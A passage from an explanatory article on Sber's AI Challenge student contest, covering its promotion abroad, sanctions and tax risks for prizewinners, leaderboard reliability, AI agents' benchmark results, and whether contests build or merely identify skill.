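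The state has reasons to want more specialists soon. In December 2022, Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, estimated that about 100,000 IT workers, roughly a tenth of the total, had left Russia that year. In 2023 he put the shortage at 500,000 to 700,000 workers. These estimates are several years old and cover the whole IT industry. AI tools have since taken over much routine programming, so the shortage in late 2026 could be quite different.

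A contest might also encourage emigration. A prize in an international competition looks good on an application to a foreign university or company, and none of the published conditions require winners to stay in Russia. An internship is a better way to keep a student in Russia than a cash prize, because it provides a job and colleagues in Moscow or St Petersburg. That might be one reason Sber values the contest as a source of interns, but the bank has not given this reason.

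### How entrants abroad hear about it

Foreign readers mostly learn about the contest from text written by Sber. In 2024, IT News Africa and the African technology blog JBKlutse published nearly identical articles with the same quotation from Vedyakhin, and IT News Africa's appeared under a journalist's name. In 2026, *Real-world cases, high competition, and young AI talent*, published by MENews247, a news site for the Gulf states, reproduced an English version of the May announcement, including the line about a springboard for Russia.

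Its registration link carried the tag "india". Website owners use such tags to count the visitors each advertising campaign brings. АПИ-Урал published a link with the same tag for readers in the Urals, so the site may have counted some Russian and Gulf visitors under the Indian campaign. This may not have affected the number of participants recorded from India, since entrants presumably gave their country when they registered.

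In India, Internshala, an internship website for students, listed the contest as an event organised by Sberbank. It promised visibility at the Moscow conference and called the contest useful for building a profile in AI. In Kazakhstan, Astana Hub stressed the prize money, which it gave in dollars but described as a ruble equivalent.

The reported number of countries with entrants fell after 2021 and then rose. RUSSOFT reported about 80 in June 2021, while the contest was still under way. The organisers counted 47 in 2023, and The Hans India reported 65 in 2024, before the total rose to 75 and then 95. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 might have caused the drop. But the 2021 figure may also include people who registered and did nothing more, while the 2023 figure may not.

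### Travelling to Moscow

The contest is online until the ceremony in Moscow, so most foreign entrants never need to travel. Some finalists seem to have travelled, though, since Kulakov met entrants from India and the Netherlands.

The announcements do not specify who pays for flights, hotels and visas, or for the adult who would have to accompany a 12-year-old. Return flights from Delhi and a few nights in a hotel for two people could easily cost more than the lowest Beginner prize, about $640. It is also unclear whether a winner who stays at home still receives the full prize.

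Cards from foreign banks stopped working in Russia in March 2022, when Visa and Mastercard suspended their business there. That year, the American and British governments advised their citizens against all travel to Russia. A family from either country should check the current advice before accepting an invitation, particularly if the child or a parent also has Russian citizenship.

### Sanctions and the prize money

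None of the advertisements for foreign students mention that Sber is under sanctions. The main American, British and European measures date from 2022:

| | Measure against Sberbank | Basic rule, without a licence or exemption |
|---|---|---|
| United States | blocking sanctions, 6 April 2022 | do not receive money, goods or services from the bank or provide them to it |
| United Kingdom | asset freeze, 6 April 2022 | do not deal with the bank's money or make money or other economic resources available to it |
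| European Union | removal from the SWIFT payment-messaging network, June 2022; asset freeze, 21 July 2022 | much the same as in the United Kingdom |

Governments change their sanctions lists and issue licences for particular kinds of payment. The current entries for Sberbank on the three official lists contain the rules that applied in December 2026. A winner should check them, and preferably ask a lawyer, before accepting any money.

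Under the American rule as introduced, a student in Ohio could not accept even the smallest prize without a licence. The rule covers US citizens and permanent residents everywhere, and anyone in the United States. An Indian student at an American university would therefore also need a licence, but an Indian student in Mumbai would not. British and EU rules similarly apply to their own nationals abroad and to everyone on their territory.

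Refusing the prize may not be enough, because the sanctions also restrict what people can give the bank. A program that solves one of Sber's problems could count as a service under the American rule, or as an economic resource under the European one, since that term includes intangible assets. Sber advertises the tasks as real problems from its business, which weakens the defence that a student's program was only a school exercise. Choosing a task from another company might reduce the risk, but some of those companies are also under sanctions, and Sber would still be running the contest.

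Young people from these countries still take part. Sber's 2026 list of participants' countries includes France, Germany and the Netherlands. The Hans India reports that the 2024 winners came from Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada, which has its own sanctions against Russia. Whether the Canadian winner received any money, and how, is not public.

India and Kazakhstan have not joined the Western sanctions, so their citizens can generally accept a prize, but they may have trouble receiving it. Since 2024, the United States has threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Sberbank and other blocked Russian companies. A student's prize would hardly count as significant, but a cautious bank may reject any transfer from Sber because it would earn almost nothing and could lose access to dollars. Sber might be able to pay through another bank, or into an account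 that the winner opens in Russia. The published conditions do not describe a payment method.

Tax could reduce the prize as well. The one-million-ruble prize for research papers at AI Journey is a pre-tax amount, and the AI Challenge prizes may be too. Russia normally taxes residents at 13% on incomes of this size and non-residents at 30%. If no exemption or tax treaty applied, a student living in Russia who won 300,000 rubles would keep 261,000, and one living in India would keep 210,000.

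### Educational exchange or promotion?

The contest can reasonably be seen as an educational exchange. Ilya Paklin, who took part as a Beginner in 2025, told the AI Alliance he liked that anyone could enter without a complicated selection process. Kulakov said that talking to other entrants had given him ideas for new projects. A pupil in Ethiopia or Nepal can work on the same problems as one in Moscow, and may have few similar opportunities at home. The IOAI similarly argues for keeping education apart from politics. Under its regulations, admitting a team implies no position on a territory's status and only ensures equal access to the olympiad.

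There is also a strong case for calling the contest promotion. A state-controlled bank under sanctions pays for it, advertises it and issues press releases about it at home and abroad, and awards the prizes at a conference where Putin regularly appears. A Sber executive describes the result as a gain for Russia. Whatever the children think of the bank, their photographs and interviews help present it as a friendly technology company.

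Sber can want good publicity and still give a 15-year-old in Bangladesh an interesting summer. The objection to promotion is weaker if the students know what they are taking part in, and the organisers could do much better at telling them. The English announcements include Vedyakhin's remarks about Russia, but a child in Germany who sees the prize fund gets no warning that accepting a share of it might be illegal. Sber could easily add a paragraph about sanctions, payment and travel next to the registration form, though it might deter some entrants.

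## What does a prize show about a student's skill when AI can write the code?

A leaderboard score comes from one set of test items, so it only estimates how well the model would do on others. In the spam example, with 100 hidden messages, chance typically moved a 90% model's score by 3 percentage points. With 1,000 items, this typical difference, called the standard error, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 points.

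Repeated attempts add to the problem because entrants keep their best score. If somebody uploads 50 models that are all 90% accurate and make independent mistakes, the best will score about 92.1% on average. Suppose this entrant, B, competes with A, who has a better model but uploads only three versions of it:

| Entrant | True accuracy | Uploads | Expected best score on the leaderboard | Expected score on new items |
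|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 3 | 91.8% | 91% |
| B | 90% | 50 | 92.1% | 90% |

B will usually be slightly ahead on the leaderboard, but A would win nearly four times in five on a new set of 1,000 items. If B's 50 models are so similar that they share 80% of the chance variation, picking the best one gains about 1 point instead of 2.

A contestant can even climb a leaderboard without training a model. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no for 1,000 items. The contestant uploads 100 lists of random answers, flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, and then takes the majority answer for each item. The combined list will score about 60% on those 1,000 items but only 50% on new ones.

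### How organisers can reduce the role of luck

Contests usually protect against this by keeping a second hidden test set for the final ranking, as on Kaggle, a large platform for machine-learning contests. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that this makes the final ranking more reliable but leaves the public scores, which entrants see during the contest, inflated. Kaggle therefore also limits how often entrants can upload and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores.

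Similarly, under its 2025 rules, the IOAI showed contestants their scores on a validation dataset during the contest and used a separate test dataset for the results. The separate dataset matters all the more because the IOAI scales scores between the organisers' simple baseline solution and the best contestant's result. If the baseline is 60% accurate and the best contestant reaches 90%, those become 0 and 100 points, and a contestant with 85% gets 83.33. One percentage point of accuracy gained by luck is then worth 3.3 points.

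A harder final also makes the weaker model less likely to win by luck. Suppose two finalists have models that are 99.0% and 99.2% accurate on an easy task. On 1,000 test items, the weaker model would come out ahead roughly a third of the time. If a harder version of the task lowered their accuracy to 80% and 84%, the weaker model would come out ahead only about 1% of the time. But if the final reuses the hidden test set from the main stage, any luck from that stage carries over.

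An oral defence can expose a leak or a lack of understanding, but it does nothing about random error.

The AI Challenge makes its tasks harder for the final, and at least one team defended its work in 2026. The organisers have not said whether they use a second hidden test set.

### How serious is overfitting in real contests?

Fitting a solution too closely to the leaderboard, a form of overfitting, seems to be less common than the theory suggests. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of the platform's first 15 years, reports that the two scores generally rise and fall together, though some contests had large gaps between them.

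One reason may be that most entrants try sensible ideas rather than upload random lists, and an idea that improves the score on one test set usually improves it on another.

The top places are less secure. *MS MARCO* (2021) examined a leaderboard for programs that rank search results. Its public test had 5,793 queries, and the researchers also ran every entry on 45 private ones. They redrew the queries at random 1,000 times to see how much the ranking changed. On the private queries, the top public entry came fourth on average by one metric and third by another. This drop doesn't prove overfitting, because scores vary about 11 times as much on 45 queries as on the public test, and an entry that starts in first place can only move down. But it does show that first place may mean little when the test set is small.

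The risk also grows as organisers keep reusing a test set. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how to run such contests, describes each reported score as leaking a little information about the hidden data. It gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged the danger.

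The AI Challenge received an average of 4,400 submissions per task in 2026. If a task had only 100 hidden test items, the difference between first and third place could easily be luck, whereas with 10,000 items the number of submissions would hardly matter.

### AI agents in machine-learning contests

Even a perfectly accurate score measures only the program, and by 2026 an AI agent could often write a competitive program without human help. Such an agent inspects the data, writes code, runs experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next.

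Researchers usually test these agents on MLE-bench, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and built from 75 past Kaggle contests. *MLEvolve* (2026) describes the design. Machine-learning engineers chose the contests from 586 candidates. They judged that an experienced engineer could solve 22 of them in under two hours, 38 in two to ten hours, and the other 15 in more than ten. An agent normally gets 24 hours per contest. The designers held back part of each contest's training data as a new test set, and they compare the agent's score with those of the people who entered the contest.

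An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on Kaggle. According to *MLE-World* (2026), gold in a contest with 1,000 teams requires finishing in the top 12.

In 2024, the best agent that OpenAI tested won a medal in 16.9% of the contests. Results have since improved enormously. The later figures here come from *Pro² Agent* (2026), a paper from November 2026:

| Agent | Year | Time per contest | Contests with a medal |
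|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master | 2025 | 12 hours | 29.3% |
| R&D-Agent | 2025 | 12 hours | 35.1% |
| InternAgent | 2025 | 12 hours | 36.4% |
| Pro² Agent | 2026 | 48 hours | 76.0% |

Pro² Agent won 57 medals, 19 of them gold. It had four times as much time as the three older agents, so the table makes the progress look somewhat larger than it was. It beat AIBuildAI-2, another recent agent, by 5.3 percentage points, but that is only four contests, and the result comes from a single run.

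Other researchers have reported the best of several runs. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that in 54 of 75 contests, its agent won a medal at least once in three attempts, and notes that this is not the same as an average medal rate. An agent with a 50% chance of a medal on each attempt would, on average, win at least one in 87.5% of contests. Still, ScienceFlow had won a medal in 35 of the 75 contests within four hours.

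Medal counts can also rank agents in the wrong order. *MLE-World* ran several agents three times each on 17 contests. One agent won six golds and another won three, but the agent with three produced valid solutions in 96% of runs, compared with 78% for the other, and beat a larger share of the human teams on average. The agents won 31 golds in total, 17 of them in a single contest. *MLE-World* therefore based its conclusions on the average share of human teams beaten.

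The comparison with people is rough because most of them competed before good AI assistants existed. Kaggle winners also often publish their methods, so the language models may have learned some of the solutions in training.

Memorization can't explain every result, though. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave a group of them 18 problems from a school olympiad in informatics, six from each of three years. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, including on the 2026 problems, which came out after the developers had trained these models. The problems are programming puzzles with exact answers and no messy data, but the results show that the best models can now write difficult code.

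### How close are these tests to the students' tasks?

Some AI Challenge tasks closely resemble the ones in these tests. The example in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) is a Kaggle contest in which entrants had to determine whether a Reddit comment broke a given rule. This task is much like VK's on users' complaints, and perhaps harder, because some rules did not appear in the training data. The paper includes an AI agent's solution.

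The closest match to AIRI's task, in which students built a security agent, is *AppSci-Bench* (2026). It tests whether AI can build AI agents for jobs such as banking and compliance. Two people also attempted each task, with about four hours and an AI coding assistant. Working alone, the AI scored lower than the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either of them.

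The better of two attempts has an advantage over a single one, so this result isn't a clear win for people. If the AI and the two people were equally good, the better person would still beat the AI two times in three. The paper concludes that neither side is consistently ahead. Since the people also had AI assistants, the experiment measures what a person can add to AI, which is also the useful thing to know about a contestant in 2026.

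The most direct comparison with school pupils comes from the IOAI, which planned a separate contest in August 2026 for AI systems to attempt the same problems as the students. According to IOAI's *AI Model Track*, the systems would have two six-hour sessions with three tasks each, and up to 50 attempts per task. A human could only start the system with a short prompt from the organisers and restart it if it stopped. In the rules, IOAI (2026) also asked the companies to declare their systems' tools, running costs and internet use.

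Even full results from that contest would not show how many students a gold-medal system had beaten, because the organisers planned to calculate each system's score relative to the best AI. Companies could also choose a pseudonym after seeing their results, so the weakest results may not be linked to a company.

Nobody has published a test of an AI agent on the AI Challenge's own tasks. But most of the individual tasks, like MLE-bench contests, provide a dataset and a metric and require entrants to upload a file of answers. A good agent could probably produce a competitive entry for several of them in two days, the time available to an entrant who registered on the last day.

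If AI assistants narrow the gaps between finalists, the rankings could also become less reliable. Suppose that without AI, the true accuracies of the finalists' models have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If each score has a standard error of 0.95 points, about 91% of the variation in scores reflects real differences. If everyone then uses a similar AI assistant and the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points, the share drops to 22%. Most of the variation in scores would then come from chance, though the leaderboard would look as precise as before.

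### What contests allow

The AI Challenge's published conditions don't limit the use of AI assistants, and they require entrants in the School Students category to "be able to use AI". That could mean working with a chatbot or coding assistant, or using ready-made neural networks such as DINOv2. A ban on AI assistants would be almost impossible to enforce because people enter the contest from home over several months.

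A supervised contest has more control over which tools students use. IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025) allowed contestants to use ChatGPT 4o to improve code, find bugs and ask questions, but excluded DeepSeek R1 and more advanced models as "too powerful for the educational objectives". The organisers also excluded software that automatically chooses and tunes a model, and blocked the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow, partly to stop contestants from bringing in code from practice tasks they had solved at home.

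By August, stricter rules allowed only the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) per query, and banned all other chatbots and coding assistants. The organisers also monitored and recorded the contestants' screens. An IOAI medal from 2025 is therefore fairly good evidence that the student can write and debug a machine-learning program with little help.

The Australian Informatics Olympiad went further and banned language models and other AI tools entirely. The Australian Maths Trust's *2025 AIO Rules and Requirements* (2025) still allowed contestants to bring textbooks, handwritten notes and printed source code.

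Kaggle is much more permissive. Around 2025, its standard contest rules allowed automated machine-learning tools that entrants had a licence for, and counted a small subscription to a language model as a reasonable expense. Companies that hold contests there can set stricter conditions.

Organisers could also allow AI and require entrants to say how they used it. Teams in a student AI contest run by the US Department of Energy must certify that their project is original and that they have identified and credited all AI tools, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Requirements and Deliverables*. Organisers can't easily check this, but a student who has written down which parts the AI did can at least answer questions about them. The AI Challenge could adopt such a rule with almost no extra work.

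Everyone at the IOAI had the same assistant, but when pupils work at home with unrestricted AI, one may use a free chatbot while another pays for an agent that runs experiments for 48 hours. The AI Challenge attracts entrants from countries as different as Germany and Nepal, so a prize may partly reflect what a family can afford.

### What is left to test?

If AI can write the program, a contest can still test whether a student chooses a worthwhile problem, notices faults in the data, judges results correctly and defends their decisions. The AI Challenge tests some of these skills more than others.

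The AI Challenge hardly tests whether students can choose a problem. Companies write the tasks, supply the data and define the goal, and entrants choose from two or four tasks. By contrast, one track of the Department of Energy's contest awards points for identifying a real problem in the community and explaining why it matters. An AI Challenge winner may be excellent at this, but the prize doesn't show it, except perhaps for teams, which have to decide how people will use their prototype.

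The contest is better suited to testing whether students can find faults in data, since the companies provide real datasets. Egor Pokroev's discovery of a leak in the VK task is the best-documented example. An AI agent can also run the standard checks, but it is harder to know whether a suspicious column would exist in real use. That depends on how VK's moderators work and when the company records each piece of information, which the files may not show. Asking the company is valuable, even if the answer lowers the student's leaderboard score.

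Entrants also have to judge their own results. Someone who has tried 50 versions needs to realise that the best score probably overstates how well that version works, and should test it on data that played no part in choosing it. A contest with a second hidden test set rewards this caution, but without one, an entrant who skips the check may win.

Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank told В городе N that the entrants' solutions sometimes surprise even experienced experts from the largest technology companies. A surprising solution says less about a student's skill in 2026 than it would have in 2021, because the idea may have come from an AI assistant. The experts can find out only by asking the student about it at the defence.

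Prepared slides are weak evidence of skill because AI can write those too. Answers to follow-up questions are better evidence. An examiner could ask a student who entered a floor-plan program to predict its score if half of the plans omitted the total area, and then run the program to check. A student who understands the program should be roughly right, whoever wrote the code. Kiselev's team answered the organisers' questions, but neither he nor Sber has described the questions or how much the answers counted.

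A prize won by a team that gave a serious defence is therefore stronger evidence of its members' skill than a high individual score alone. An employer could get much of the same information by asking a prizewinner to explain the solution for 20 minutes.

### Do contests build skill or find it?

A prize can be good evidence of skill even if the contest taught the winner nothing. It is harder to find out whether contests build skill, because the students who enter already differ from those who don't. They tend to be more interested in the subject, and often have better teachers or parents who work in the field. Entrants might therefore do better than their classmates later even if the contest had no effect.

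The best evidence on whether contests identify skilled students comes from mathematics. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed the careers of several thousand people who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations later, so the olympiad seems to have measured a real ability. They also compared contestants who had just made a medal threshold with those who had just missed it, and found no sign that the medal itself improved their careers.

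Opportunity also mattered, since contestants from low-income countries later published about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with equally high scores. A strong result from a pupil in Ethiopia may therefore show as much talent as the same result from a pupil in Moscow, but lead to fewer papers. Both findings concern supervised exams without computers, so they apply only partly to a contest taken at home with AI assistants.

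There is some evidence that students learn from contests. In *A Study on Student Performance, Engagement, and Experience With Kaggle InClass Data Challenges*, Julia Polak and Dianne Cook (2021) studied contests in university statistics courses. Some students had to predict a category, others a number. On exam questions about both kinds of problem, students tended to do relatively better on the kind they had met in their own contest. This comparison largely avoids self-selection because it doesn't compare students who chose to compete with those who didn't. But the classes were small, and the contests were part of courses in which students also had lectures and a teacher.

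Contests may also influence what students want to do. In a survey of more than 15,000 first-year students at American colleges, Kelly Miller, Gerhard Sonnert and Philip Sadler (2018) found that those who had entered science and technology competitions were more likely to want a career in these fields at the end of school. This held after the researchers accounted for the students' earlier career interests. But the survey relied on what students remembered about themselves years later, and two pupils who both liked science at 14 could still differ in how much they liked it.

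AI Challenge entrants say they learned a lot. Georgy Bogdanov, the 2025 Beginners winner, told the Artificial Intelligence Alliance that he had learned to choose a strong idea, drop weak solutions quickly and manage his time. He also said he was already interested in mathematics and programming. Fyodor Stepin said he learned to explain the technical side of his work. Nika Smirnova said the tasks get harder at each stage, so entrants have to keep improving.

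These accounts are specific enough to be believable, and two of them describe skills that are still useful when AI writes the code. But all three come from the organiser's announcement for the next season, and somebody who gave up early might describe the contest differently. Kiselev, who already solves such problems at work, said he enters contests because he enjoys the variety and the competition, and didn't mention learning.

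Dmitry Chekhlov failed to qualify one year and nearly won a prize the next. The contest may have taught him a great deal, but he was also a year older and clearly interested in the subject, so it is hard to separate the causes of his progress.

Sber could investigate this with its own data. Entrants who narrowly reached the final and those who narrowly missed it are probably about equally skilled. If Sber gave both groups a supervised test a year later, any difference in their scores would mostly be due to the final and what followed from it. Sber would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect (a fifth of a standard deviation), so it might have to combine several seasons.
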